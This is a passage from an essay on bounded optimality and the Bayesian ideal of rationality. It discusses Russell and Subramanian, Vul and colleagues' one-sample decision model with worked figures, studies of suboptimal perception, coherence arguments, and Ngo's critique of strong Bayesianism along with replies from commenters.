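They therefore propose bounded optimality. Let M be a machine and l a program that it can run. V(l, M, E) is the average utility when M runs l, including the effects of any delay. A bounded-optimal agent runs

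l_opt = the program l, among those M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 programs. Only a tiny fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best average result against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules. So some program always meets the standard of doing as well as any program the machine can run, whereas usually no program can meet the standard of perfect rationality.

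In a small example from the same paper, an agent has three procedures for answering a question. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their answers are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent knows that it has exactly 7 seconds, it should run the slowest. But suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and an unfinished procedure is worth nothing. The slowest procedure then has a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.21. The 5-second procedure has a 50% chance and an expected value of 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better. An agent that runs the 5-second procedure will sometimes get a bad outcome, such as finding that the deadline was 9 seconds away and that it could have had 0.7, even though it was running the best program available to it.

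The standard depends heavily on the range of environments, which somebody has to choose. If that range were a single chess position, the best program would be one that printed the winning move by luck, as with MacFie's single questions.

Bounded optimality is also very strict, since it counts any shortfall from the best of those programs as a mistake. Russell and Subramanian offer a looser version, asymptotic bounded optimality. In its average-case form, a program meets this standard if there is some number k such that, on a machine k times as fast, it does at least as well as any other program on the original machine. A program that needs a machine four times as fast is then basically sound, but it is hard to say the same of one that needs a machine a billion times as fast.

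### One sample or three

In *One and Done*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) ask how much thinking is worthwhile for an agent that cannot directly access the probabilities in its own beliefs. The agent can only draw samples, which means it imagines possible outcomes, each as often as it believes that outcome is likely. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might imagine the traffic a few times and take the route that is faster in most of those imagined cases.

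Suppose that each day her belief gives one route a 70% chance of being faster, and that this belief is calibrated. The favoured route varies from day to day, and she can find out which it is only by sampling. With one sample, she picks the favoured route 70% of the time, so the chance that she picks the faster one is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

If she draws three samples and follows the majority, she picks the favoured route 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3) and is right about 61% of the time (0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3). An ideal agent with the same belief would always pick the favoured route and be right 70% of the time.

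Now suppose she makes many such decisions in a row. On top of the time she spends sampling, each decision takes as long as drawing ten samples. She earns 1 for a right choice and nothing for a wrong one.

| Samples per decision | Picks the favoured option | Right | Earnings per 1,000 sample-lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random guess) | 50% | 50% | 50.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 52.7 |
| 3 | 78% | 61% | 47.2 |
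| 5 | 84% | 63% | 42.3 |
| Ideal agent, no thinking time | 100% | 70% | 70.0 |

She earns the most by taking one sample, because further samples improve her accuracy too little to make up for the decisions she no longer has time to make. Skipping the third sample when the first two agree would save time, but she would still earn only 49.4. Vul and colleagues found that rules that stop early in this way lead to nearly the same number of samples as rules that fix the number in advance.

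The result depends on the payoffs and on how long each decision takes. If a wrong choice loses her 1 instead of nothing, she earns more by taking five samples than by taking one (18.0 against 14.5). If wrong choices again carry no penalty, but each decision takes only as long as five samples, not counting the sampling itself, she does best by guessing at random.

With one sample, she picks the less likely option in 30% of cases. These choices are all mistakes when judged against the ideal agent's, because each has a 30% chance of being right when the other option has 70%. They are not mistakes when judged against the best program, provided that sampling is the only way she can consult her belief. If the bridge were the favoured route every day, a program that always chose it would be right 70% of the time without drawing any samples, and her sampling would be wasteful.

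The retraction test gives different results for her pick and her policy. If she drew 100 more samples after picking the less likely route, she would probably find that most of them favour the other one and take back her pick. But she would not take back her policy of drawing one sample, because she knew from the start that it would sometimes lead to such picks.

The sample can be treated as a test of her own belief. When a single sample favours the tunnel, there is a 70% chance that her belief favours it too and a 58% chance that it is faster, so choosing it is the best she can do with what she has worked out so far. The clinic's agent is in a similar position when it sends home an ill patient who tested negative, but her misleading result comes from her own head, which already held the information for a better choice. Under Premise 1, her pick is therefore a mistake, but it seems better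 to say that she was unlucky in what came to mind.

Some evidence suggests that people think this way. Vul and colleagues discuss an earlier study that asked people to predict, for example, the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median prediction was close to the Bayesian one, but individual predictions were spread out roughly as samples from the posterior would be. Other psychologists have objected that if two samples per person explain the data, the account is qualitatively different from a Bayesian one. Vul and colleagues can accept that a few samples represent a belief badly, because they claim that a few samples are often enough to choose an act.

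### Deciding how long to deliberate

The driver could try to improve on her policy by deciding each day how many samples to draw. Suppose that this decision takes as long as drawing one sample and that she always decides to draw one. Her earnings fall from 52.7 to 48.3, which is less than she would earn by guessing at random. She might first consider whether the decision is worth the time, but that takes time too, and so does deciding whether to consider it. Someone who had to justify each stage of deliberation by a further calculation would never act.

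Judging whole programs stops this regress. A program that always draws one sample can be the best one available without calculating that it is, or having any step for deciding how long to think. A more elaborate chess program might estimate how difficult a position is before allotting time to it. Making the estimate also takes time, so the step belongs in the program only if it improves the program's average result. Nothing has to justify the step while the program is running.

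Whoever designs the program faces the regress again, because they must decide how long to look for a better one. But the benefits of that search can outweigh the effort over thousands of decisions, and a program can be the best available even if its designer stopped looking too early to know this. The regress of justification therefore ends, though a person who wants advice must still decide when to stop looking for better advice, and may never find out whether her method is the best she could have used.

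### Human perception and the choice of costs

Vul and colleagues start from the observation that human behaviour often approximates an ideal Bayesian observer's. In *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev and Denison (2018) quote a similar sentence from earlier in Vul and colleagues' paper as one of the claims they want to counteract. They review eight classes of suboptimal judgement in perception, including misplaced thresholds, poor trade-offs between speed and accuracy, and inappropriate confidence.

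In a typical experiment, a person reports which of two stimuli she has seen. To calculate the best possible performance, researchers usually assume that the only imperfection is random noise in the senses. They also assume that the person adopts the probabilities and payoffs set by the experimenter and chooses optimally. Rahnev and Denison call any departure from the resulting prediction suboptimal.

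Such departures are common. In one reanalysed experiment, 17 people judged whether a pattern of stripes was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise, in four sessions of 480 trials each. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the person favoured one answer significantly more often than an unbiased observer would, and people tended to keep the same bias across sessions. A group whose members have opposite biases can look nearly optimal on average. People also tend to repeat their previous answer, even though the previous stimulus carries no information about the present one.

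Some of these people may have been doing well by a different standard. Rahnev and Denison suggest, for example, that people in detection tasks may prefer missing a faint signal to reporting one that wasn't there, because a false report can look like lying. If so, it makes sense for them to be cautious about reporting a signal.

But if we may choose the penalties after seeing the behaviour, we can make anything look optimal. At the crudest, we could assign a penalty of 0 to whatever the person did and 1 to everything else. The same problem can arise more subtly in the sampling example. Suppose a psychologist sees someone draw three samples per decision when their belief gives one option a 70% chance of being right. Three is the best number if the rest of each decision takes between about 34 and 55 times as long as one sample. Five is best between about 55 and 81, and the best number keeps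 rising with longer times. Unless someone has measured how long a sample takes, the claim that people think for the optimal length of time rules out very little.

The remedy is to settle first how much time and effort thinking takes, or to predict how behaviour will change when that amount changes. Vul and colleagues tried the second approach on 25 published experiments in which people repeatedly guessed which of two options would pay. They estimated how many samples people drew from how often they chose the better option, and found that the number rose with the amount of money at stake (a correlation of 0.61). This supports their account only weakly, because any theory in which people try harder for more money predicts the same result.

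Rahnev and Denison recommend that researchers stop asking whether people are optimal and build detailed models of how they perceive and decide. That is good advice for psychologists, but a critic who wants to call a person's choice a mistake still needs to know what the person was trying to achieve and how much time and effort thinking took. The critic cannot infer either from that choice alone.

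### Whether coming closer to the ideal helps

The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have argued that people who can't meet the Bayesian ideal still benefit from approaching it, at least where coherence is concerned. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* summarises Staffel's result that incoherent credences can always be moved towards coherence in a way that is guaranteed both to make them more accurate and to reduce the losses a bookmaker could impose. Konek thinks the strategy behind this argument needs a small tweak.

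Suppose someone gives 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to a dry day. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Only one ticket will pay, so she is sure to lose 20 cents. Her squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether it rains or not. If she lowers both credences to 55%, the sure loss falls to 10 cents and the total error to 0.505. At 50% each, she has no sure loss and a total error of 0.5.

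The guarantee covers some ways of becoming more coherent, but not all. If she lowers only her credence in rain, from 60% to 40%, her credences become perfectly coherent. But if it then rains, her error is 0.72, higher than before.

Moving a single credence closer to the ideal agent's can also lead to worse decisions. The doctor who takes a positive test to mean a 90% chance of illness is 40 percentage points above the ideal agent, but she still treats the right patients. A doctor who believes the chance is 15% is only 35 points below the ideal agent, but he treats nobody because 15% is under the clinic's threshold. Correcting one of two errors can do similar harm, as the theory of the second best implies. If someone always underestimates her journey to the airport by 20 minutes and her watch is 20 minutes fast, correcting only the watch may make her miss her flights.

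We can bound the total loss of an agent that is ideal except for slightly wrong beliefs. Suppose it receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so its total reward is at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. It knows what its first reward will be for each act. After that, whatever has happened so far, its probability for any event at the next step is within 0.01 of the true probability.

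We can picture the course of events that the agent expects and the real one as running together and parting with a chance of at most 1% at each step. By step t, they have parted with a probability of at most 1 − 0.99^t. A reward can differ by at most 1 between the two, so the agent's estimate of any plan's value is wrong by at most

Σ 0.9^t × (1 − 0.99^t) = 1/(1 − 0.9) − 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99) = 10 − 9.17 = 0.83

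At worst, the agent overestimates the plan it chooses by 0.83 and underestimates the best plan by the same amount. It can therefore lose up to about 1.65 out of 10 because of its mistaken beliefs. Reducing the belief error to 0.001 lowers this limit to about 0.18. But if the agent looks further ahead, with a discount factor of 0.99, it could lose up to 99.5 out of a possible 100 with a belief error of 0.01, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. The bound limits only the worst loss, so an agent with larger errors may still do better than one with smaller errors.

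In *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, Daoust raises a difficulty with measuring how far someone's credence is from the ideal one. We have to imagine an ideal agent with the same relevant knowledge, since it would be unfair to compare a person who hasn't seen how a coin landed with an ideal agent that has. But people can know that they are not ideal, and an ideal agent can't know this about itself, because it would be false.

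Daoust's example comes from an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. After reading about Linda, a fictional woman with a history of political activism, about 80% of the participants judged that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose you learn that you make errors like this, and you sensibly decide to rely on experts for questions about probability. To find out how close this policy comes to the ideal, we would need to compare you with an ideal agent that also knows it makes such errors, and there can be no such agent.

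One reply is to measure distance only for requirements that don't depend on what a person knows, such as coherence. Daoust finds this too narrow, because most Bayesian requirements, including conditioning, do depend on it. One could also measure distance from the truth, but that no longer explains why the *Bayesian* ideal should matter to people. The best-program standard avoids the difficulty because it compares a person's method with other methods the same brain could use, which can include keeping track of one's errors and asking an expert.

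### A different kind of thing

In *Against strong bayesianism*, Ngo questions whether an ideal Bayesian does anything that people could approximate. Ngo doesn't object to Bayesian statistics, but criticizes the view that Bayesianism defines an ideal of rationality that should shape how we think about less capable agents.

The argument starts with Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that consists of a gigantic lookup table. If the table listed the best action for every sequence of inputs that could occur in the next million years, Blockhead would behave perfectly for that long, but studying it would teach us little about reasoning, because it only looks things up. Ngo thinks the ideal Bayesian is similar. To leave out no possibility, it has to list every possible computer program and work out how a universe that followed each one would develop. A person who hears a noise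 and wonders whether it was the cat is doing a different kind of thing, not just a smaller version of this.

In a fictional dialogue by Ngo, Alice tries to follow her friend Bob's advice to be more like an ideal Bayesian. Such an agent has already drawn every conclusion from its old evidence, so she proposes to ignore her own old evidence. It considers every hypothesis, so she wonders how much time to spend on hypotheses about evil demons. She also offers to calculate her credences to many decimal places, and to stop testing hypotheses by prediction, since an ideal agent can assess a hypothesis just as well after seeing the evidence. Bob rejects each proposal as unsuitable for someone with limited time and human biases. His remaining advice includes starting from base rates and updating often, which Alice points out is not specifically Bayesian. Ngo concludes that each piece of advice should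 be judged on its own merits.

A commenter on the essay compared the ideal Bayesian to a Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine with the greatest possible efficiency. Nobody can build one, and its equations alone won't make a car engine more efficient, but a good engine designer still knows about it. A character in *nostalgebraist bayes a kinda sorta masterpost* uses the same comparison to argue that Bayesian mathematics describes the optimal update even when we can't compute it.

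This is a good defence of the ideal as a limit. The driver's 58% is more informative once we know that nobody with her belief could exceed 70%. But the comparison also supports Ngo's view, because a Carnot engine reaches its maximum efficiency only by running infinitely slowly, and so delivers no power. An engineer who wants power must give up some efficiency, and the driver must similarly give up some accuracy to earn the most in the time she has. Drawing more samples would bring her choices closer to the ideal agent's but lower her earnings.

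Another commenter objected that scientists constantly learn from limits that nothing real reaches. Computer scientists compare algorithms by how they behave on ever larger inputs, and physicists study gases as if they had infinitely many particles. A third person answered that such limits can mislead, since the matrix multiplication methods that are fastest in theory are impractical for any realistic matrix. They concluded that each new use of a limit needs evidence that it works. That answer seems right. Ngo added that where we have no well-tested theory, as with intelligence, we easily overrate whatever mathematics we have, because proofs look like progress.

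Economists use Bayesian agents as a useful fiction, and one commenter who studies conflict between AI systems defended using them in that field too. The commenter argued that ideas such as costly signalling are hard to state precisely without assigning beliefs and preferences to the agents. Ngo accepted that this could work in very simple models, but doubted that it gives much insight into complex ones. In Ngo's view, calling real agents "boundedly rational" is like studying infinitely large animals to learn about "boundedly sized" ones.

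The most concrete reply came from someone who had worked on a large company's spelling and grammar checker. Years of changes had obscured that part of the program combined a prior with evidence. The commenter reconstructed the formula and found that two exponents in it differed for no apparent reason. The programmers had fitted them to data, and some of the data used to test the program had also been used to train it. Correcting this and constraining the two exponents improved the checker. The commenter found the fault only by asking what the calculation would look like if it were Bayesian, though it's obvious even without Bayes' theorem that a program shouldn't be tested on its training data.
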